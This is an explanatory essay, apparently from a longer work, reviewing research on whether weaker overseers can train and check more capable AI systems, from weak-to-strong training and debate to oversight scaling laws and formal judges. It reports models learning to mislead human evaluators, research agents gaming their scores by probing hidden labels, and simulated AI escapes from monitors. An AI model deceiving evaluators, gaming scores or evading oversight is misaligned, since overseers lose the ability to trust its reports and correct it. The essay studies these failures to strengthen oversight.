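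As in Alexander's theorem about machines that build other machines, the builder is superior only in a narrow sense, and practical work rarely depends on the extra assumptions. The builder can also check a successor's proof that a particular action is safe and accept the conclusion, even if both use the same formal system. Löb's theorem only prevents the builder from approving all future proofs without seeing them.

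Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss ways for a builder to approve successors as strong as itself. One is to construct an endless series of systems in which each can approve the next without the logic ever becoming too weak to do so. Another is to prove only that the goal will hold for some unspecified number of steps, so that every generation can use the same argument. A builder could also work with probabilities and be almost, but never completely, certain that its reasoning is reliable. These proposals have problems too. For example, a builder that trusts its successors too easily may put off a task forever, because it can always prove that one of them will do it later.

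The result has very little bearing on current AI systems. Developers test a trained network and release it if the results seem good enough, a kind of evidence the idealised builder never uses. Nobody proves that all the network's future actions will be safe, and the network doesn't prove that its actions are safe before taking them.

### Undecidability

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) uses another impossibility proof to argue that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

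The argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction, for example by running forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop. The procedure would therefore be wrong about that program.

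Any harmless program can be extended with an instruction to do something harmful once the original program stops. The extended program causes harm if and only if the original stops. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore always tell whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof rules out any procedure that works for all programs, so even developers far more capable than their system couldn't have one. The result therefore gives no reason to require that developers be at least as capable as their systems.

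Less ambitious checks also remain possible. Developers can prove that particular programs are harmless, or restrict themselves to simple kinds of program for which such proofs are always possible. They can also refuse to run anything they can't prove harmless. This rule would exclude some harmless programs and nearly all of today's AI systems, but developers less capable than their system could follow it.

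## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger system?

A checker who misjudges an answer makes one mistake, but a supervisor who misjudges an answer during training may teach the system to repeat the mistake. A weaker party could therefore be good at checking a stronger one, as the results on debate suggest, and still be bad at training it. Amplification deals with this problem by making the supervisor stronger. Researchers have also tried leaving the supervisor weak, hoping the system will learn something better than its supervisor teaches.

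### A small model as the teacher

It is hard to test how well people could train a system that surpasses them, because they may not know which of its answers are correct. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. They used models related to GPT-4 that had so far learned only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

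For each task, the researchers first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers. The supervisor then labelled new examples, getting some of them wrong, and the researchers trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision, and called this result the ceiling.

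The measure of success was the share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling that the student recovered. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, the ceiling is 90 per cent, and the student gets 75 per cent, then the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half of the gap. A student that copied the supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

This measure doesn't show how large the gap is. A student that scores 89 per cent, with a supervisor at 88 and a ceiling of 90, has also recovered half the gap. Developers also need correct answers to calculate the measure, so they couldn't use it on a task that no person or test can judge.

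Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, supplied the labels. Larger students recovered more than smaller ones. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 per cent with supervisors close to their own size.

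The third task is the closest to how developers train chatbots. The student acted as a reward model, predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. If the supervisor scored 60 per cent and the ceiling were 75, the student would score 61.5. Burns and colleagues left open why this task went so much worse than the others, and concluded that today's training from human feedback will probably work poorly on superhuman systems unless researchers improve it.

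"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports a different improvement for each task. For the language tasks, an added training term rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when the label disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students. In chess, training in steps helped, with the small model training a slightly larger one, which trained an even larger one. This did little for the language tasks and nothing for the reward model. For reward models, the share recovered rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first practised predicting the text of the conversations, without seeing which answers people had preferred.

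### Pointing to an ability the student already has

The large model has already learned a great deal from text. Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor's labels therefore only need to indicate which of the model's abilities the developers want, and don't have to teach it new ones.

Suppose a large model has learned a thousand ways to sort film reviews into two piles, for example by whether the reviewer liked the film or by whether the review mentions the director. Its supervisor labels reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but is right only 60 per cent of the time, and its errors are random. Out of 1,000 labels, sorting by whether the reviewer liked the film will match about 600. An unrelated way of sorting will match about 500, and hardly ever more than 560. Training that looks for the best match will therefore select the right way of sorting. If the model can already tell favourable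 reviews from unfavourable ones 95 per cent of the time, it will be 95 per cent accurate after training, even though its supervisor was only 60 per cent accurate. The supervisor's random errors cancel out, as they did for the models that learned from weak chess players.

Some evidence from inside the models supports this explanation. On a selection of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used a simple formula to read the correct answer from the large model's internal activity, and it was right 72 per cent of the time on average. After they trained the model on the supervisor's flawed labels, a formula of the same kind was right 78 per cent of the time, not far below the 82 per cent that the model reached when they trained it on correct answers. So training on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, although the researchers needed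 correct answers to find the formula.

Two mathematical papers from 2026 give similar explanations for simplified models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on earlier proofs that a student starting from random settings fails to learn. They prove that a student can surpass its supervisor if earlier training has brought it close enough to the right solution. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that a small network can learn a task from a weak specialist by drawing on what it has already learned, while keeping its other abilities. Both results depend on assumptions about the data and the networks that real language models may not meet. The results also suggest that a supervisor can't draw out an ability the student doesn't have.

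### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

The student in the film example might also be able to predict what the supervisor will say. Doing so would match all 1,000 labels, while judging the reviews correctly would match only about 600. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favors copying the supervisor. A weak supervisor can succeed only if the student finds the intended ability easier to learn than the supervisor's errors.

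A student is more likely to outperform its supervisor when the supervisor's errors are random. If the supervisor instead labels every review containing the word "not" as unfavourable, the student can easily learn that rule and repeat the mistake. In early tests, Burns and colleagues found that students improved more on their supervisors when the errors were hard to imitate.

They also saw students pick up the supervisor's errors during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 for the reward models, but finding that point requires knowing the correct answers. Yao and colleagues derive a similar pattern, in which the student improves and then levels off at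 a point that depends on the supervisor's bias.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, because a student has to disagree with its supervisor to surpass it. If the supervisor gets 40 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, a student that corrects 20 of these mistakes and makes 5 new ones scores 75 and contradicts the supervisor 25 times. Developers who want this improvement have to let the student overrule its supervisor, usually without knowing which of them is right in a particular case.

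Burns and colleagues warn that people may be easier for a model to imitate than small models are. The large models in their experiments had not been trained to imitate small ones, but a future system that has read enormous amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. It could then learn to give that answer even when it could produce a better one. People may also make different kinds of errors than small models do. A small model might make mistakes on rare words, while a person checking a million lines of code might approve anything that looks tidy.

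Yang and colleagues seem to have found part of this problem already, in 2025 research cited in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). In their study, strong models behaved as intended on requests that the weak supervisor understood, but remained misaligned on others. A supervisor who tests such a model only on questions they understand will find nothing wrong.

Burns and colleagues may also have made the task too easy, because the text their models had read contained human answers to similar questions. The students may have drawn on those answers, and there may be nothing similar to draw on for abilities beyond the human level. The researchers partly addressed this with an experiment in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a much better model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student did far better than AlexNet, and it can't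 have relied on labels it had seen before. But people can classify such pictures, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a weak supervisor can bring out an ability that no person has.

### Training that makes answers more convincing

Burns and colleagues measured how accurate their reward models were but didn't use them to train a chatbot, which might have learned to exploit the reward models' errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models this way on two tasks, then tested how well people could judge their outputs.

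In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version of the training used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another used a general reward model trained on the public's votes on chatbot answers. In the second task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests.

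The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. These time limits applied only to the evaluation, not to the training.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
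|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in people's approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models barely became more correct. With the specific reward model, people did worse than chance. They were trying at least as hard, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled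 people much less often.

But the experiment had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that its code cut the passages very short. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models were never given the passage. Since neither had the text needed to identify the right answer, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

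Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50. They then left out the text that was missing from the original. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original, didn't fall as the reward rose. They blame the original result entirely on the missing text, but this test suggests that the older language model or the way it was prompted also played a part. They didn't repeat the evaluation with people or retrain the models in the other two settings.

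In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that many companies still have to shorten texts. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it. This is only partly convincing, because a hurried reader can at least look up one suspicious quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do.

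The programming result is better evidence, though it depends on the verdicts of ten students. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in real products that learned from users' reactions.

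The people in this experiment probably weren't less capable than the models. The answer key for the passages came from people with no time limit. The evaluators had too little time, and the reward models didn't have access to the passage, which even a very capable judge would have needed. The experiment therefore supports the oversight requirement much more than the literal one.

### Commenting instead of grading

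A supervisor who can't tell whether an answer is correct may still notice that it ignores one of the conditions in the question. Jin and colleagues therefore had weak models comment on a strong model's answers, which the strong model then revised.

The weak model by itself solved only 40 per cent of 60 problems from a mathematics competition, but its comments raised the strong model's score from about 72 to 75 per cent, or from 43 problems to 45. With another pair of models, comments raised the score on a test of following instructions from 62 to 72 per cent, but on difficult science questions only from 50.5 to 52 per cent.

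Part of these gains may have come from trying again. When the strong model had 16 attempts at each instruction, at least one succeeded 78 per cent of the time without comments and 91 per cent with them. When the researchers deliberately reused a comment that had spoiled a correct answer, wherever they could find one, the figure was still 88 per cent. They didn't test how well the strong model would do if it revised its answers without any comment, which would have separated the effect of the comments from the effect of trying again.

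Jin and colleagues also used the comments for training. They compared the strong model's answers with and without a comment, and trained it to respond as if it had read the comment. Its average score for following instructions rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent at its peak. On 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent, a gain of about five questions, but fell to 39.3 per cent by the end.

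However, the researchers used an answer key to select the weak critic's comments, keeping only those that led to a correct revised answer. The method therefore wouldn't work for judging whether a plan is safe, because that question has no answer key.

### AI agents that improve the training

In 2026 Anthropic had nine AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, look for better ways for a small model to train one about eight times its size (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The main task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent.

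One of their methods, which recovered 78 per cent, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines its label with the student's estimate. Suppose the supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time on such examples and labels an answer good, but the student gives it only a 10 per cent chance of being good. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is about 21 per cent (0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.27)), so the method rejects the supervisor's label. Like the confidence term, this method relies on the student's estimates already being fairly accurate.

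The 97 per cent is probably too optimistic. The agents never received the correct labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score best. In the programming task, they ran the programs to see which worked and ignored the supervisor. The researchers say they predicted none of this, and that their attempts to prevent it led the agents to find new ways to cheat.

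Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop them. Both worked for mathematics, but only the best method also worked for programming. When the researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the model gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they didn't draw out the model's own opinion well enough. Understanding the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. They could still understand them all the same, but they don't expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results.

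A weaker supervisor can train a stronger system towards a goal, and the system may get further towards it than the supervisor could. But the supervisor can't guarantee that the system has learned the intended goal. For example, one system might pick the safest plan, while another picks the plan its supervisor will think is safest. If the supervisor judges 80 out of 100 plans correctly, the two systems behave identically on those 80, and the supervisor prefers the second system on the other 20. Another thousand labels from the same supervisor would only favour the second system more. To favour the first, developers need reliable information from another source about at least some of the plans the supervisor misjudges.

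## How does oversight fare as the capability gap grows?

A supervisor who misjudges some of a system's work may be able to get better information from the system itself, even if it is unreliable. Bowman and colleagues tested this in 2022 using sandwiching, a design the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. It requires a system whose ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the system without the experts' help, and the experts mark the answers at the end because they can catch mistakes that the non-experts had no way of noticing.

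In the experiment, an answer key took the place of the experts. Some people answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams. Others answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups answered with and without a language model to talk to. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
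|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best method of asking | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, or readers with enough time (estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With the model's help, people scored about 10 points higher than the model at its best, and 18 to 28 points higher than they did alone.

Bowman and colleagues didn't think that talking to a model would be enough to oversee more capable ones. They showed participants the correct answer after every question, so people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers wouldn't have that advantage. On both the stories and the exam questions, they left out a participant who had done better alone than the model. People also sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When the participants' combined vote on an exam question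 reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

### Knowing when to defer

The participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This doesn't show that talking did any harm, since people probably talk for longer about harder questions. But it fits a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

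This strategy could produce the whole gain. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 out of 100 questions and guesses the other 57 from four options. About 14 of the guesses will be right, so the person scores 57 alone. The model also gets 57 per cent right. If the person answers the 43 and copies the model on the other 57, about 33 of the copied answers will be right, and the total is about 76, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. The person hasn't evaluated anything the model wrote. (The example is a little generous, because people don't always know what they know, and questions that people find hard are probably harder for the model too.)

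The gain disappears as the model improves. If the next model answers the same 43 questions correctly and does as well as before on the others, it scores 76 by itself, and the person adds nothing.

Recchia and colleagues accept that this doesn't explain the results on the stories. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up in the text. This was real checking, and they could do it without having read the story.

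Recchia and colleagues tested how people do when they have little knowledge of their own to add, using questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions with two options each. They could talk to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which had answered exactly three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People knew that the model was usually but not always right. They scored 55 per cent before talking to it and 71 per cent afterwards, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying its answers.

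Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had got it wrong, although in 20 of those 72 the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Their overall accuracy was 71 per cent, so they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This didn't raise their accuracy overall, although an unplanned analysis found that it helped them when the model was wrong.

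A second study gave people a better chance. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. Before answering each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right three times out of four, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list got 73 per cent of the questions right, and those without it got 74 per cent.

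After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even if they earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer on contract law may contain several true statements about contracts, and a person who confirms some of them may then trust the conclusion too.

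Ten other people answered the questions by searching the web and never saw GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73 per cent, so on average the answers seem to have made little difference. But two of the ten scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, and these two people made only five and six mistakes, so each must have been right on at least half of those 12. The group was small, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random. Still, these two scores show that a person with a search engine could find many of the errors that most of the overseers missed.

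### Four games between an overseer and its opponent

These experiments each test one or two gaps in capability. Studying how oversight changes as the gap widens takes many pairs of overseer and system, which is expensive with people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses language models of different strengths in both roles, across four games.

They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as its opponent. The standard formula from chess then gives the overseer's chance of success:

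chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. If the ratings are equal, d is 0 and the overseer has a 50 per cent chance of success. That chance falls to 24 per cent when the overseer is 200 points behind, and to 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. How much a gap in general capability matters may depend on the game. If each general point adds half a point of game skill for both players, a general gap of 400 points puts the overseer 200 points further behind in the game. At some levels, extra capability may make no difference. For example, even a bright toddler can't play chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

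After fitting lines to the results, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points above the overseer.

| Game | Overseer | Opponent | Estimated success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge who decides which side is right | Two debaters | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Five villagers who try to vote out an impostor | The impostor | 13.5 |
| Code | An inspector who looks for a hidden flaw in a program | The programmer who put it there | 10.0 |
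| Wargames | A monitor that tries to contain an AI in a story | The AI, which tries to escape | 9.4 |

At this gap, the judge gains almost nothing from the debate. Debate looks clearly best because a judge guessing at random would already be right 50 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win the other games, but this seems wrong for Mafia. Suppose the six players vote someone out at random each day. They have a one in six chance of picking the impostor on the first day. If they miss, the impostor eliminates one of the four remaining villagers overnight, and the next random vote has a one in four chance of finding the impostor. If that fails too, the impostor soon wins. Random voting therefore succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and more often if the game begins at night. Villagers who win only 13.5 per cent of their games would do better to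 vote at random.

The capability gap doesn't explain all of the low figures. In Wargames, more capable models were better monitors but hardly any better at escaping, so the overseer's low success rate probably comes mostly from how the game works rather than from the opponent's strength. A third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the outcome also depended on what that model judged plausible.

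In the code game, more capable programmers won more often, and their results improved faster than the inspectors'. But this was because they more often produced a program that met the game's conditions. Among the programs that did, strong programmers' flaws were no harder to detect than weak programmers'. Even the strongest programmers didn't win significantly more than half of their games against the weakest inspectors. The 10 per cent estimate therefore seems to depend on extending the fitted lines to models stronger than any that played.

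Debate results improved with stronger judges and did not change with stronger debaters, which looks like an ideal pattern. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult. A more capable judge may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating arguments. If so, the pattern might disappear on questions that only the debaters could answer, which are the questions for which people would need debate.

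### Overseeing in steps

An overseer much weaker than the system it needs to oversee could work in stages, much as amplification does. It checks a slightly stronger system, and if that goes well, that system checks a stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and have calculated when it helps.

Suppose a system is 400 general points above its overseer, and each general point adds one point of skill on either side of the oversight game. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 400 points when the two are equally capable. If the overseer checks the system directly, the gap cancels this advantage, and the overseer succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With two steps, the overseer first checks a system 200 points above it, which leaves it a 200-point lead in the game and a 76 per cent chance of success. That system then checks the final one, another 200 points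 up, with the same chance. Both steps must succeed, so the overall chance of success is about 58 per cent (0.76 × 0.76).

If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 24 per cent of the time, so both succeed 6 per cent of the time. The table extends the calculation to more steps and to a game that favours the overseer.

| Steps | Game favours neither side | Favours the overseer by 400 points | Favours the overseer by 800 points |
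|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |

Dividing the gap into more steps makes each check easier but adds opportunities to fail, so it helps only if the game already favours the overseer, and then only up to a point. The calculation multiplies the steps' chances of success as if they were independent. But a mistake in the first step might leave a system that deliberately approves the next system, which would make the real chance of success lower.

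Equal capability is neither sufficient nor necessary, as in the plagiarism example. An overseer as capable as the system fails half the time in a game that favours neither side, while one 400 points weaker succeeds 91 per cent of the time in a game that gives it an 800-point advantage. A rule requiring equal capability would allow the first arrangement and forbid the second. Developers may improve their chances more by changing the task, for example by requiring work in a form that is easy to check, than by finding a more capable overseer.

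Even a 91 per cent success rate is poor by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite a US requirement that aircraft have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight. Under the Elo formula, an overseer needs a lead of 800 points to fail about once in 100 games, and 2,000 points to fail once in 100,000. No experiment has tested whether the formula holds for leads that large.

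Small risks also add up if developers have to repeat the process for every new generation of systems. If oversight succeeds 94 per cent of the time and a single failure is permanent, the chance that it has never failed drops to about half after 11 generations.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The information the overseer gets is part of what favours one side in a game. In many earlier experiments on debate, the judge couldn't see the text that contained the answer, so the debaters helped simply by quoting it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and only had to decide whether the answer was correct.

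A strong model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle about patterns in coloured grids. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and explained why. A weaker model judged the answer. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers when given only the proposer's arguments for them.

The researchers measured the judge's performance by averaging two scores, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising wrong ones. This penalises a judge who approves everything. If 70 out of 100 answers are correct, such a judge is right 70 per cent of the time but scores only 41 on this measure.

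| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) | How often the judge checked for itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7, 65.2 | 14.0 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5, 12.5 | 14.0 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5, 28.8 | 15.7 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7, 59.0 | 1.4 | 31 |
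| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2, 52.0 | −0.2 | 53 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. The lower figure comes from the first pairing, where the gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The gains in the last two pairings are too small to distinguish from chance.

The size of the capability gap doesn't explain why debate helped some judges and not others. Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash a great deal, even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself and the stronger model solved five in eight. The judge gpt-oss-20B gained nothing from debate, although it was nearly as good at the task as the stronger model it was paired with.

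Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82 per cent after hearing only the proposer, but in 31 per cent after a debate, when it mostly summarised the disagreement instead. People may make the same mistake when they treat an AI reviewer's comments as a substitute for looking at the work.

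Because the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Debate helped mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong answers, an error that does more harm in training than rejecting correct ones. In the pairings where it helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before.

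Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time as judges who saw the full debate. The theorems about debate depend on a long exchange that narrows a disagreement to a single step, which doesn't seem to have happened here. Developers who want a verdict on one answer can probably save money by asking for a single critique.

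In all three successful pairings, the judge's score also ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so developers could have got much the same result by taking the critic's verdict directly. A judge that checks for itself is more valuable if the critic might lie, but the critics in this experiment always argued for the side they had chosen. The results show that a weak judge can use a more capable critic that is trying to be right, but not how well the judge would do if the proposer and the critic, which were the same model, shared a reason to mislead it.

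### Handing the logic to a solver

Developers can give a weak judge a tool that doesn't make logical mistakes, rather than adding a more capable critic. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a solver, a program that checks whether precise statements meet precise rules.

In one FormalJudge example, a user asks an AI agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if the trip involves a flight, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. A judge that reads the whole record might see that the total is within budget and approve the trip. FormalJudge first uses a language model to turn the request into separate rules and pull the facts from the record. A solver then confirms that the $750 total is within budget, finds that the hotel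 booking starts a day before the flight arrives, and rejects the trip.

The language model only has to answer small questions, such as when the flight arrives. The facts come from the record of what the agent did, so the agent can't win approval by explaining its choices persuasively.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with judges and agents from one family of models, the largest about ten times the size of the smallest. The judges had to identify which records contained results an agent had made up. Ordinary language-model judges were right 78 to 85 per cent of the time about the smallest agents, but only 62 to 71 per cent of the time about the largest. With the solver, accuracy stayed between 91 and 96 per cent for agents of every size, and even the smallest judge was right more than 90 per cent of the time about the largest agents.

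This is good evidence that a weak overseer with the right tool can sometimes keep up with a much stronger system. But the study treated the majority vote of three leading models as the correct verdict, so 90 per cent accuracy means 90 per cent agreement with that vote. If all three models missed the same kind of deception, a judge that also missed it would be scored as correct.

FormalJudge was also less accurate on the two other tests, which covered unsafe actions and complicated requests. Even with a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the judge, it was right only 64 to 84 per cent of the time, although it still beat every alternative the researchers tried. They attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes leaves out a rule or misreads a fact. If the Paris user had also asked for a quiet hotel, somebody would have had to define "quiet" before the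 solver could check it.

In another test, agents received the list of rules they had broken and tried again. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7 to 99.8 per cent in three rounds. Exact feedback evidently makes mistakes easier to correct. But an agent also learns from it which checks it has to pass, so the score may have risen faster than the agent's safety on anything the rules don't cover.

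### Tests with an answer key

All these experiments need a way to tell which verdicts are right, so they use tasks that somebody can already judge. Most of the tasks are also short, such as a question with two options, a single program or a five-turn story. Overseers of AI research would have to judge work that takes days and has no answer key. But they could wait for results, run their own experiments or ask colleagues, which the judges in these tests mostly couldn't do.

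In the four games, the opponents worked against the overseer because the researchers had told them to. A model that plays an escaping AI in a story may not be able to carry out its plan in the real world. But a system that had learned in training to deceive its overseers might be much better at it than one following instructions. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to work against the overseer, but they couldn't retrain many of the models they used because those models were proprietary.

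Task difficulty is perhaps the most important thing these tests hold constant. As systems improve, developers give them harder work, so the overseer faces both a stronger system and harder questions. In the experiments, usually only the system gets stronger. A judge that does well on problems that a 2025 model could solve may do much worse on problems that only a 2026 model can solve. To measure this, researchers need problems that are too hard for the judge but whose answers they can establish another way, such as mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs hidden from the judge.

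## What do human organisations show?

Hospital boards, government ministers and company directors regularly have to judge long, specialised work that they couldn't do themselves and can't check against known answers. Their experience gives some idea of how much people need to know to direct such work, although the comparison with AI is limited because the specialists they direct are also human.

### Leaders who were good at the work

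Amanda Goodall, a researcher on leadership, argues that organisations of experts do better under leaders who are experts in the organisation's main activity. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009), she followed 55 British universities through national research assessments in 1992, 1996 and 2001. She scored their presidents by how often other academics had cited their work, adjusted for discipline, and counted the departments that received top grades.

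The presidents of the five universities that improved most between 1992 and 2001 had an average citation score of 13.6, compared with 3.1 at the five that improved least. Universities whose presidents scored 10 points higher in the early 1990s gained, on average, about 2.4 more top-graded departments by 2001.

Measuring the president's citations first and the university's results later makes it less likely that the university's success attracted a famous scholar. Goodall also found that universities with more top departments in 1992 didn't have significantly more cited presidents in 2001. But the president's citation score in 1996 didn't significantly predict improvement over the next five years, and she couldn't show that universities improved when they appointed a more cited president. A university that had decided to put research first might hire a distinguished scholar and also improve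 for other reasons.

Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2015), in *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments*, found a similar pattern among 169 heads of American economics departments. Research output later rose more in departments whose heads had more citations. One standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures spread around their average) more in a head's citations went with an extra rise of half a standard deviation in the department's output. The number of papers a head had published showed no such link. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect.

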